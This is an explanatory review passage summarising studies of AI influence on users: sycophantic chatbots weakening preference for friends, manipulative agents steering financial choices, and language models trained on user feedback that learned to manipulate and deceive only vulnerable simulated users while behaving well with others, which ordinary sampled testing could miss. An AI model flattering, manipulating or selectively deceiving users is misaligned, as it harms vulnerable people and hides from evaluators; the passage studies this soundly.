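*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, and others with a neutral or challenging one. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect is small, and the discussion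 topics involved unwise plans or behaviour, where sycophancy should matter most. The result compares sycophantic AI with neutral AI rather than with no AI, because the group without AI took only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured this preference weekly.

Two other results from the paper would lead a developer to pick the sycophantic AI if they went by people's immediate choices, but the neutral one if they went by people's later satisfaction with friends and family. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. But in the three-week study, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

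Deliberate manipulation can have much larger effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial decisions with an AI agent. They moved towards harmful options in 61.4% and 59.6% of cases with two kinds of manipulative agent, compared with 28.3% with a neutral agent. Without a comparison group, the harmful shifts that happen even with a neutral agent would be wrongly attributed to manipulation.

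### Influence that systems learn in simulation

Shi and colleagues, like Ibrahim and colleagues, decided in advance how each AI in their experiments should behave. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned that training itself could lead a system to influence people because this improves its score. The evidence for this concern comes from simulations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes training language models to get good feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. Training on feedback can therefore produce targeted manipulation that nobody asked for, although real people may be harder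 to identify or manipulate than simulated ones.

Such targeting would be hard to find with ordinary tests. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contains some, they may give the system high ratings, because training favoured whatever earned good feedback from users like them. Researchers would be more likely to find the problem if they read the conversations themselves, or compared what users want now with a record of what they wanted before they started using the system.
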